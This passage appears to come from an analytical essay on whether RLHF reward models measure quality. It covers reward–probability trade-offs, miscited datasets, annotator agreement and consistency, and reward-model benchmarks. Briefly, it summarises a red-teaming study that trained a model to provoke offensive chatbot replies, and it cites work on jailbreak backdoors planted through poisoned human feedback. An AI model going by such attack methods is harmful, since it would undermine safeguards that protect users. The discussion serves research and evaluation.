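The theorem doesn't imply that those 25 points slope downwards either, because its constant is fixed only for a given model and way of sampling. In the three-text example, halving the temperature means squaring the aligned probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. The average reward then rises from 1.35 to 1.62 and the average log-probability falls from −1.33 to −1.45, which is a trade-off, but their sum also changes, from 0.02 to 0.18. If the prior instead favours the high-reward text, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, halving the temperature raises both the average reward, from 1.74 to 1.95, and the average log-probability, from −0.82 to −0.72. Tan and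 colleagues offer a derivation for some truncation methods, but it relies on simplifying assumptions and they present it as an intuition. The −0.93 is best read as an empirical finding about these models and this reward.

The result is harder to interpret as a finding about quality. At a temperature of 1, every truncation method gave a lower average reward than sampling from the model's full distribution, and higher temperatures gave higher rewards. But Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which sampling methods that favour likely text greatly improved its quality. Aligned models may behave differently, or the reward model may have overrated odd text. Human ratings could have helped distinguish these explanations, but nobody rated the replies.

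The +0.38 correlation pools replies to 1,000 different prompts, and the reward carries an arbitrary offset for each prompt, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between prompts. The paper does not give the correlation among replies to the same prompt, the one relevant to the ranking claim. Length may also matter. The log-probability of a whole text falls with each extra token, so a reward model that favoured short replies would raise the correlation. The offsets are less of a problem for the corpus figure, since every scheme answered the same prompts.

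### The citations behind "helpfulness or concision"

Tan and colleagues are open about the step from reward to quality. They write that, strictly speaking, the result describes a trade-off between average log-probability and average reward. They then argue that people often use reward functions to reflect preferences for notions of quality such as helpfulness or concision, and so "we can interpret this result as a probability–quality trade-off." Elsewhere they say that researchers often operationalise quality through the reward model, and in their plot captions they state that the reward function measures quality. They also note that a developer may want lower-reward text to counter overfitting to the reward function, thereby conceding that reward and quality can differ. An earlier version of the paper had the more neutral title *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*.

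The claim is an interpretation, and it is accurate as a description of common practice. But the abstract opens by referring to quality "as judged by a human reader", and common practice is no evidence that the reward matches a human reader's judgment. The sentence about helpfulness and concision cites two works from 2022 as support.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) looked for harmful behaviour in a chatbot by using another language model to write questions that would provoke offensive replies. A classifier estimated the probability *p* that each reply was offensive. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the question-writing model received a reward of −log(1 − *p*), so a reply with a 10% chance of being offensive earned it 0.11 and a reply with a 90% chance earned it 2.30. Any output without a question mark received −3.

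A high reward in this set-up marks a bad reply, by design. With the weakest KL penalty, the trained model's questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, compared with 3.7% for questions written without such training. At that point, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", for example asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The reward served its purpose, but the experiment does not support reading reward as helpfulness or concision, since designers can choose what a reward stands for.

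Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measured something else again: how hard a dataset is for a given type of model. They train the model to predict labels twice, once with the input text and once with a blank in its place, and compare the results. The score for a single example is

log₂(probability of the correct label given the text) − log₂(probability of the correct label given a blank).

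Suppose a model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. If it gives the correct label a probability of 1/3 without the text and 0.9 with it, the text contains 1.43 bits of usable information about the label. A high average over a dataset means that the labels are easy for this model to predict. The researchers compared two datasets for this task with one on whether sentences are grammatical, and found that some of the hardest examples were mislabelled.

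Applying the measure to preference pairs could show how well a model can learn the annotators' choices, which is relevant to the prediction claim, but not whether those choices were good. If annotators always picked the response with more exclamation marks, the dataset would be very rich in usable information because a model could easily learn that rule.

The citation probably comes from the card for the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which asks anyone who uses the data to cite this paper. SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. In a discussion thread titled *Any Discussion in the original paper*, a reader complains of finding no mention of the dataset in the paper. The reply, which gives Ethayarajh's email address, explains that the team built the dataset afterwards with the paper's methods. SHP is relevant because its makers meant the labels to reflect which response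 is more helpful, though they warn that the preferred response is not necessarily the more factual one. That intention is not enough to show that a reward model trained on the labels measures helpfulness, and the labels don't measure concision specifically.

### Which preferences trained the reward model

Tan and colleagues also seem to be mistaken in crediting Perez and colleagues with the "helpfulness dataset" that supplied their prompts and trained their Llama 2 reward model. The models came from Rando and Tramèr (2023), who name Anthropic's preference data as their source in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected those data to train assistants that were both helpful and harmless.

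A wrong citation matters here because Rando and Tramèr trained the reward model only on the harmlessness part of the dataset, HH-RLHF, which also has a helpfulness part. They used both parts for the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate the chosen responses, but only the harmlessness part for the later stages. They report the reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs in which the safe response scores higher than the unsafe one. The seven-billion-parameter version trained on clean data had an accuracy of 73%.

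Other releases from the project fit this account. The baseline language model on the group's download page is ethz-spylab's *rlhf-7b-harmless*, and according to the card for a *Reward Model* released with a related competition, higher values indicate safer behaviour. Tan and colleagues do not name the exact files they used, so they may have had a helpfulness version that Rando and Tramèr do not describe in their paper. Judging by the published description, though, the reward in the Llama 2 experiment was a harmlessness score.

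Helpfulness and harmlessness are different targets. If someone who has lost their key asks how to get into their own house, a refusal is harmless but useless, while a clear explanation of how to open the lock is helpful but might score poorly for safety. In *RewardBench* (2024), the predecessor of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, the reward model RM-Mistral-7B agreed with 72.0% of Anthropic's helpfulness labels but only 50.9% of the harmlessness labels, about what random guessing would achieve. Another model in the same comparison reached at least 70% on both, so a single score can accommodate both targets to some extent, though it doesn't do so automatically.

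If the reward was a harmlessness score, then the −0.93 correlation reflects a trade-off between probability and estimated harmlessness. That would also weaken the researchers' explanation for the +0.38 correlation, which was that the reward model had learned preferences for helpfulness and the prior had probably seen related text. The theorem and the measured correlations would still stand, and only the word "quality" would have to be replaced.

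### Rewards without a reward model

Tan and colleagues extend their result to models that developers align without any reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, from Rafailov and colleagues (2023), which trains the policy on the preference pairs directly. The extension works by running the formula for p₊ backwards. Given a prior p and any aligned model q, it defines the implicit reward

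r_q(y) = β · (log(q(y)/p(y)) + log Z).

With this reward, q is by construction the ideal aligned model. For the three texts, the log ratios of aligned to prior probability are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Adding log Z, which is 1.03, recovers the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. In practice Z is unknown and differs from prompt to prompt, so the implicit reward has the same undetermined offsets as an ordinary one.

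The implicit reward measures how much more likely a text became during training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the prior on pirate stories and the probabilities become 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The log ratios are −0.92, 0.85 and −0.69, so the second text, presumably the one most like a pirate story, now has the highest implicit reward. The formula gives a value for any two models that assign every text a nonzero probability, whatever caused the difference between them.

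For a model trained with DPO, the difference does come from preference data, which makes it more relevant to quality than a difference produced by training on pirate stories. Reading the implicit reward as quality still requires every assumption needed for an ordinary reward, plus some about the training. The optimiser must have come close to the best solution, because otherwise the ratio also reflects whatever it failed to learn. The ratio also includes side effects, so if training on short, polite answers made the model worse at French, good French would get a lower implicit reward. An ordinary reward model is at least separate from the policy, so a developer can score the policy's texts by a standard that the policy did not define.

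In their DPO experiment, Tan and colleagues used a model based on Mistral 7B that Lee and colleagues (2024) had trained on 192,000 examples of preferences about qualities such as clarity, tone, informativeness and harmlessness. They computed the implicit reward from the probabilities of the trained model, q, and the reference model, p, and found a correlation of −0.97 with log-probability across corpora, even stronger than with the explicit reward. But the implicit reward is, up to scale and a constant, log q(y) minus log p(y), and it is being correlated with log p(y). If log q varies less than log p from one corpus to the next, subtraction alone produces a strong negative correlation, whatever the annotators preferred.

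## Studies of the labels: what annotators' choices record

Whether developers fit a reward model or use DPO, the ranking claim depends on why annotators chose as they did.

### A vote and a choice

Stanford's SHP dataset, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, contains 385,000 pairs of comments. The comments in each pair reply to the same post, which contains a question or an instruction. The posts cover 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. A comment counts as preferred if it is newer than the other but has a higher score.

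Suppose one comment is posted at 9:00 and ends with 20 points, while another is posted at 11:00 and ends with 35. The later comment had less time to collect votes, so a head start can't explain its higher score. If the scores were reversed, the earlier comment might lead only because more people had seen it, so the dataset would exclude the pair.

This rule removes one confounder but leaves several others. People vote for jokes, for opinions they already hold and for comments that the first few voters pushed up the page. Many voters never read both comments, so the difference in scores may reflect different audiences. The rule also makes the chosen comment in every SHP pair the later one. Later commenters can improve on earlier answers by correcting them or adding a missing step, but they may also use phrases like "as others have said", which don't make a comment better. A reward model could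 learn to give higher scores to both habits.

Anthropic's helpfulness data come closer to a deliberate comparison, because the same person read both replies and was asked to choose between them. Paid online crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two replies at a time and picked the more helpful one. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) counts 118,000 such pairs in the training set, alongside 42,000 for harmlessness. But Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, and some may have chosen by tone or by which reply was quicker to read.

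An annotator's choice also depends on which replies were offered. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reproduces a pair from Anthropic's combined data in which the user wants to play a prank on a nerd at school. The chosen reply suggests tricking someone gullible into handing over their wallet or phone, while the rejected reply suggests filling the victim's locker with dog poop. The label may well be a fair judgment of which reply is less bad, but a reward model trained on it still learns to raise the score of advice on petty theft.

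These details tend to disappear once a dataset is widely used. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use SHP for a task they call "Helpfulness" and report a reward model with 83.2% accuracy, meaning that it picked the later, higher-scoring comment in that share of pairs. This is good evidence for the prediction claim about Reddit voters, but not by itself for a claim about helpfulness.

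### How often annotators agree

Two annotators choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Agreement in the early projects was higher, but not by a large margin. In OpenAI's 2020 work on summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators agreed with the researchers on about 77% of comparisons, and that the researchers agreed with one another on about 73%. For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported about 73% agreement among the annotators who supplied the training data. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

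Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If chance agreement is 50%, agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46 and 63% gives 0.26. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Reported agreement between annotators is much higher in recent datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons that Nvidia released for training reward models, with a kappa of 0.89. Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. The science questions went to people with relevant degrees and the coding questions to people who had worked as software engineers. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two to justify their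 choice.

The 0.89 figure comes from a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A −3 against a 3 therefore counts nine times as much as a −1 against a 1. Judging by the spread of the final labels, 0.89 means that two annotators typically differed by roughly one point. It isn't directly comparable with the 0.46 above, which was calculated by counting all disagreements equally.

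The researchers also removed much of the disagreement before they measured it. For each pair they kept the three annotations closest to one another, and they dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. If five annotators give −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the three closest are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67, so the final label is 2, "the second response is better". Two of the five annotators preferred the first response, but the three remaining annotations nearly agree. Wang and colleagues credit the high kappa partly to this filtering and partly to stricter recruitment and quality control. Filtering is a reasonable way to build training data, since a lone outlier may have misread the question. But the kappa of 0.89 describes only the annotations they kept, so it doesn't measure how often qualified people agree about responses.

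The strength of the labels also varied with the company that managed the annotators. In the three parts of the dataset that Scale AI handled, the most common labels were near −2 and 2. In the multilingual part, which the firm Translated handled, labels clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger labels, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would have made the responses differ less. If the first explanation is right, "much better" from one vendor means about the same as "better" from another, which is a problem for any distance claim based on graded labels.

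Most preference data have only one label per pair of responses. Lin and colleagues calculate how many labels a developer would need to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share of annotators who prefer one response. An evenly split pair requires 97 labels at 95% confidence, and even a 70/30 split at 75% confidence requires 28.

Single labels are probably least reliable on close pairs. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of Anthropic's pairs 12 times each and sorted the pairs by the gap between the scores a reward model gave the two responses. In the fifth with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half of the pairs and matched the human label 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it was less consistent and matched the human label less than 50% of the time. Either those labels are close to random or GPT-4 and the crowdworkers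 used different criteria.

A result by Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, also suggests that the labels are noisy. They trained a very small language model on 30% of a dataset's human labels, had it relabel the rest, and used the new labels to train a larger model. On Anthropic's data, training on only the 30% of pairs about which the small model was most confident worked better than training on all the human labels. The small model may have learned what annotators generally choose and so corrected individual slips. However, the researchers measured success by how often another reward model scored the trained model's responses above those of the model it started from. If that reward model and the small model had picked up the same superficial habits from human preference data, the relabelled data would have looked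 better for that reason alone. When the researchers used all of the small model's labels instead of only the confident ones, they worked better than the human labels for harmlessness but not for helpfulness.

### The same annotator, twice

Two people may rate a text differently because they want different things, but it is harder to explain why one person would give the same text very different ratings on different occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They started from survey research in the 1960s, which found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. This suggests that many had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists have also described constructed preferences, which people form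 on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets with ratings on scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies in conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers searched for pairs of near-duplicate prompts that the same annotator had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

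One PRISM annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the same correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache at 89 once and 15 another time. In PluriHarms, an annotator rated a request for help in disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Both percentages need careful interpretation. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved identical replies. In the other 71, the annotator saw different replies to the same or a very similar prompt, and may have been right to rate them differently. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs count as candidates. It was 54.9% in a check that used the same similarity threshold on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs.

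The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. By the definition in the paper's appendix, 27% of the rating pairs for these four, or about 106, differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction. The headline figure includes these as inconsistencies, although the annotators had noticed a real difference. The three pairs of equivalent prompts are a cleaner test. For these, 29% of the rating pairs differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30, which is still a lot for a change of wording.

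Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. Four looked like careless reading, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's words, and one looked like a real opinion that hadn't settled. All 44 cases involved inconsistent ratings, so these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The classification also relied on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the text. Their finding that every inconsistent rating of small talk was a non-attitude follows almost directly from how they defined the category.

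Each PluriHarms annotator was given an inconsistency score to test whether inconsistency affects the final labels. The score compares how much the annotator's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts.

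This is the most worrying result in the paper, because errors that lean one way do not cancel out when developers add more annotators. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who separates mild prompts about self-harm from grave ones will get a worse inconsistency score than one who marks them all as dangerous, because their ratings within the theme vary more. Some of the people removed may therefore have been the more discerning ones. In a simulation with panels of five annotators, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Part of the effect may therefore come from changing the panel, whichever annotators are kept.

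It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to helpfulness labels, which usually record a choice between two responses. An annotator who uses 50 to mean "fine" on Monday and 100 on Tuesday will rate the greeting inconsistently, but might still pick the same response from a pair on both days. PRISM participants also begin by seeing replies from several chatbots side by side, so a greeting could get a lower rating when it appears next to a better one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between two concrete responses probably reflect stable preferences, especially where one response is clearly better. They expect problems mainly with unfamiliar or value-laden questions.

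They also answer several objections:

- **Annotators were simply not paying attention.** The inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and they vary with the content and wording of the prompt.
- **A better noise model could absorb the errors.** Such models exist, but they would treat someone with no opinion and someone whose opinion depends on the wording as two amounts of the same noise. The first response should be discarded, while the second is informative if the wording stays fixed.
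- **Repeat annotations cost too much.** A developer could show each annotator about 5% of the items twice, which adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.
- **The effect on real systems may be small.** They concede that this is open, and that nobody has yet shown that filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

The second answer is convincing for the greeting but less so for most helpfulness comparisons, where an annotator may be inconsistent just because the two responses are about equally good. Training on random choices between such responses is harmless, since over many pairs the reward model learns to score the two about the same.

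### What agreement cannot show

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. Studies of agreement and consistency test reliability, but the ranking claim depends on validity.

A little algebra shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose every pair has one truly better response, and each annotator independently picks it with probability q. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability

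q² + (1 − q)².

Suppose two annotators each pick the better response with probability q, independently of each other. They then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 73% of the time, as in the InstructGPT project, q could be either 0.84 or 0.16, because annotators who pick the worse response 84% of the time agree with one another as often as annotators who pick the better one 84% of the time. It is implausible that annotators are that bad overall, but they might be on a particular kind of pair, such as a dull correct answer against a confident wrong one.

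Low agreement is more informative. If annotators agree only 63% of the time, then under the same assumptions at most about 76% of the labels can be right. Higher agreement raises this limit but does not show that more of the labels are right.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2023) compared overall preference scores with specific kinds of error. The scores reflected a wide range of errors but underrepresented some important ones, including factual mistakes and inconsistency. Hosking and colleagues then generated responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted their judgement when they were marking errors, so asking them directly about accuracy can't fully remove the bias. Annotators who share this bias will agree with each other, and the reward model will learn that a confident tone is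 part of quality. The paper offers only preliminary evidence that RLHF then makes the policy more assertive.

Working conditions have changed since then, at least in the better-funded projects. Wang and colleagues encouraged their annotators to check claims with an internet search and barred them from using language models. This should help annotators catch factual errors, but the paper reports how much the annotators agreed, not how often they caught planted mistakes, which a test of validity would need to measure.

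There is less evidence on which other features drive annotators' choices. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models to predict the chosen response in Anthropic's data, first from the text alone and then with four extra measurements: length, toxicity, whether the response was a refusal, and how similar it was in meaning to the prompt. Adding all four raised the best model's accuracy from 72% to 83%. Toxicity alone raised it to 78% and similarity alone to 77%. Length and refusals added less, and chosen responses were only about three words longer on average. These results fit the idea that annotators avoided offensive replies and favoured relevant ones. Inoffensiveness and relevance are both arguably part of quality.

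But the result is weak evidence about how the annotators chose. All four measurements come from text the models already had, so the gains partly reflect information that those models had failed to extract. A feature can also predict choices without influencing them. If knowledgeable responses also tend to be relevant, relevance will predict the label even when annotators chose responses for the knowledge they showed.

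### Three meanings of "helpful"

Annotators asked which response is most helpful may take the word to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Ghafouri and colleagues use these three readings as an example of what psychologists call measurement non-invariance, where one question measures different things in different people. Suppose a user writes, "I lost my job this morning. What should I do?" An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative might pick a response that explains how unemployment benefits work. One who takes it to mean emotionally supportive might pick a response that acknowledges the shock and says that nothing has to happen today, and one who takes it to mean actionable might pick a response that lists two phone calls to make before Friday.

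Consistency checks cannot detect that annotators read "helpful" differently. An annotator who always reads it as "informative" will pass every repeat test. Their disagreement with other annotators looks like a difference in values, though they might all agree completely on which response is the most informative and which the most comforting. In the theory of Siththaranjan and colleagues, each annotator's reading of the word would be part of the hidden context.

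The cause matters because the remedies differ. A developer could give people different responses if they want different things from an assistant, but should rewrite the question if they only understood it differently. Interviews with annotators can help distinguish the two causes, as can statistical tests of whether groups that otherwise judge alike differ on particular items.

More detailed guidelines reduce the ambiguity. Wang and colleagues told annotators to consider, for coding questions, whether the code had enough comments and followed established style, and, for multilingual questions, to penalise responses in the wrong language. Such instructions probably raise agreement because annotators are using the same criteria, but they also change what the label means. A programmer who wants a bare one-line command may find a well-commented version worse, but a reward model trained on these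 labels will tend to score that version higher.

### When preference is the standard and when it isn't

Even a sincere and stable preference may not reflect quality. For example, an annotator may like a padded answer about boiling water because it looks thorough. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* makes this distinction: "A *pleasing* response is not necessarily a *useful* one."

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the assumption that preferences adequately represent what people value. A preference records that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. One annotator may choose a response because it is honest and another because it is kind, and their labels will be identical. Some values may also be impossible to weigh on a single scale, so that a person has no settled view of how to trade honesty against kindness. Finally,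 rational choice theory requires only that preferences be coherent, so it cannot distinguish acceptable preferences from cruel or mistaken ones.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that developers align AI systems with standards suited to their roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with preferences, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. We already judge doctors and teachers in roughly this way. On this view, a label is useful when the annotator judges whether a response meets the standard, and much less useful when they report what they liked. People also have to agree on the standard, however, and they may do so by voting or bargaining, which brings their preferences back in. Even so, preferences that people have discussed and had to justify to others are better evidence than an annotator's quick choice.

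The best reply is that in matters of taste there is no standard beyond people's preferences. If a user asks for a funny birthday poem and laughs at it, the poem was funny, and it would be odd to tell them they preferred the wrong one. For jokes, names or the style of a story, a sincere preference is close to what quality means, so the gap between preference and quality that worries Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly disappears.

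In matters of taste, a preference shows what is better only for the person who has it. An annotator's laughter at a poem is good evidence of what amuses that annotator, but weaker evidence of what would amuse a user of a different age or in another country. Most requests also mix taste with fact. The cook can decide how spicy a chicken recipe should be, but not how long the chicken must stay in the oven. Similarly, readers can decide how much explanation they enjoy, but a shorter answer about a medicine is worse if it leaves out the maximum dose, even for a reader who prefers it. A single label covers both taste and fact, and does not record which one decided the choice.

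## Prediction tests against held-out human choices

We can check how well a reward model predicts annotators' choices, even if those choices are an imperfect record of quality. Developers set aside some preference pairs before training. The trained model then scores both responses in each of these pairs, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response the annotator chose gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so a margin of 0.01 counts the same as a margin of 5.

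### The ceiling that noisy labels set

An accuracy of 70% may be close to the best possible result, which is often well below 100% because annotators disagree. Suppose that on every pair, three in four annotators prefer the same response, and the test set records one annotator's choice per pair. A reward model that always picks the majority's favourite matches 75% of the labels. It can't do better, because the texts don't show which pairs were labelled by a dissenter.

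A less perfect model that picks the majority's favourite on a share m of the pairs has an accuracy of

0.75m + 0.25(1 − m) = 0.25 + 0.5m.

If each annotator has a 75% chance of choosing the response most people prefer, a reward model that always picks that response scores about 75% against single labels. A model that scores 65% picks it on about 80% of the pairs. More labels per pair raise the highest score a model can expect. If five annotators judge each pair independently and the test uses their majority verdict, a model that always picks the response most people prefer scores about 90%.

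Some published accuracies are higher than the rate at which people agree with the labels. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to label its pairs, then asked human annotators to judge a sample. The annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a judge, agreed with it on 83.8%. The annotators also agreed with 74.8% of the helpfulness labels in the original RewardBench, on which the best reward models score about 95% overall. Individual annotators make mistakes, so a model may well match correct labels more often than they do. But models may also share biases with the model that produced the labels, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

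### Votes and answer keys

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, test separately whether a reward model predicts human votes and whether it scores correct responses above incorrect ones. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes 16,038 votes from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous chatbots. To test correctness, it uses 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as maths problems and programming tasks, and 32 responses to each. Frick and colleagues reasonably assume that an expert would always prefer the correct answer, but no expert actually made the choice.

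RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, is also mostly a test of correctness. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. This is harder than judging pairs. A model that scored the good response above each bad one 80% of the time, independently, would rank it first only 51% of the time. The method for deciding which response is good varies by domain. A program checks whether a response obeys an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u", and two language models must agree before a response counts as factually accurate. In the Focus domain, the bad responses were written for a slightly altered prompt, so they don't properly answer the original. The leading scalar model scored 98.4% on Focus but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

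RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick the factually correct response, and its hard part adds misleading differences in style and length. RMB covers 37 kinds of request for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. This variety matters for concision because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, people want a concise answer when they ask for a summary but not necessarily when they ask for creative writing. RMB's labels come from GPT-4 rather than from human votes or an answer key.

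Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, compared reward models on several of these benchmarks, including their own model, WildReward. Four of them show how far the results diverge:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard part | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 54.0 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 42.1 | 63.6 | 61.9 |
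| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 62.8 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| WildReward-8B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 62.5 | 65.6 |

A developer could truthfully report an accuracy of 90.2%, 62.8% or 61.0% for InternLM2-20B-Reward, depending on the test. The low figure for human votes may be partly due to noise, since each label is one person's choice between two strong chatbots. Noisy votes can't explain the result on RM-Bench, where the right answer is fixed in advance. The Skywork model did worse than guessing there, so style or length presumably affected its scores more than correctness did.

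Accuracy in predicting human votes supports the prediction claim for people and prompts like those on Chatbot Arena, while accuracy against an answer key supports the ranking claim only for correctness.

How well a reward model predicts votes also depends heavily on its training data and on the subject. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward models against Arena votes, excluding ties. LM Arena trained one of them, which is not public, on more than five million human-preference pairs. The other is a public Skywork model that scores a respectable 78.4 on RewardBench 2.

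| Domain | Pairs | LM Arena's model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Maths | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

These samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the public model on coding runs from about 50% to 64%, so the model may be hardly better than guessing. LM Arena's model is four times larger, but it probably also benefits from training data that resemble the test votes, and the prediction claim is conditional on that resemblance.

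Li and colleagues also used each reward model's scores to rank 18 chatbots. On everyday requests, where they had no correctness labels to add, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.25. Anyone who treated the scores as measures of quality would reach very different conclusions about the chatbots depending on the reward model.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response, so that responses given an 82% chance of being chosen are chosen about 82% of the time. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by grouping predictions with similar confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

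On the normal part of RM-Bench, Peng and colleagues used half the test pairs to fit a formula that converts score gaps into probabilities. With this formula, they report an error of 2.76% for WildReward and 8.81% for ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference pairs. This shows that the gaps contain useful information about confidence, but not that the raw gaps were already on the right scale. When the researchers kept only pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half of them, accuracy rose to 87%.

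RM-Bench has an answer key, so these probabilities are about how likely the model is to have picked the correct response, not how much better that response is. Good calibration therefore does not resolve the main objection to the distance claim.

RewardBench 2 comes closer to testing the distances between scores. Its Ties domain has 102 prompts with several acceptable answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model gives "red" 4.0, "green" 2.5 and "brown" 2.3. Both correct answers beat the wrong one, but the arbitrary gap between red and green is much larger than the gap between green and brown. The metric penalizes this. The leading scalar model scored 81.2 on Ties, while the best judge model scored 90.6.

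Comparisons across prompts are a separate problem, because training on same-prompt pairs leaves each prompt's offset undetermined. WildReward avoids this by learning from single responses. Peng and colleagues took real conversations, had a language model classify how satisfied the user's next message sounded, and trained the reward model to predict the result on a scale from 1 to 4. They measured how often a well-received response scored higher than a badly received response to a different prompt. On 948 test responses, WildReward did clearly better than reward models trained on pairs.

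This agrees with the theory, but the test favoured WildReward because its training and test labels came from the same collection of conversations and nearly the same classification procedure. About 82% of users' next messages expressed no opinion of the previous answer and only 1% were explicitly positive, so the labels rely on the minority of users who complained or seemed engaged.

### Separate qualities in a single score

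A developer who wants to know whether a response is concise needs more than a reward model's overall accuracy. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models contain information about six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For their benchmark, MRMBench, they freeze the network and train a small classifier on the numbers that its final layer turns into a score. The classifier predicts, for instance, whether people had rated the response as verbose or succinct.

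On the easier version, which has two labels per quality, the reward models in the paper's main table predicted helpfulness with 63% to 75% accuracy. Always choosing the more common label would give roughly 58%. No model ranked high on all six qualities. Accuracy was higher for verbosity, at 72% to 82%, but some classifiers may have simply given the most common label every time. That would explain why three reward models have exactly 82.2% on verbosity and five have exactly 90.9% on complexity.

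A successful classifier would not show that the score measures verbosity. The reward is one weighted sum, h · w, of the list of numbers h inside the network, but the classifier can use different weights. Information about verbosity can therefore be present in h and have almost no effect on the reward, or affect it in the wrong direction.

Across all 19 reward models in Zhou and colleagues' RMB results, pairwise accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness has a correlation of about +0.7, so models that are better at one tend to be better at the other. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless report a conflict between the two qualities, because the top ten models' rankings for them had a correlation of −0.57. These leading models have different strengths, but looking only at the best models can produce a negative correlation, since a model that is weak on one quality must be strong on the other to make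 the list.

### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

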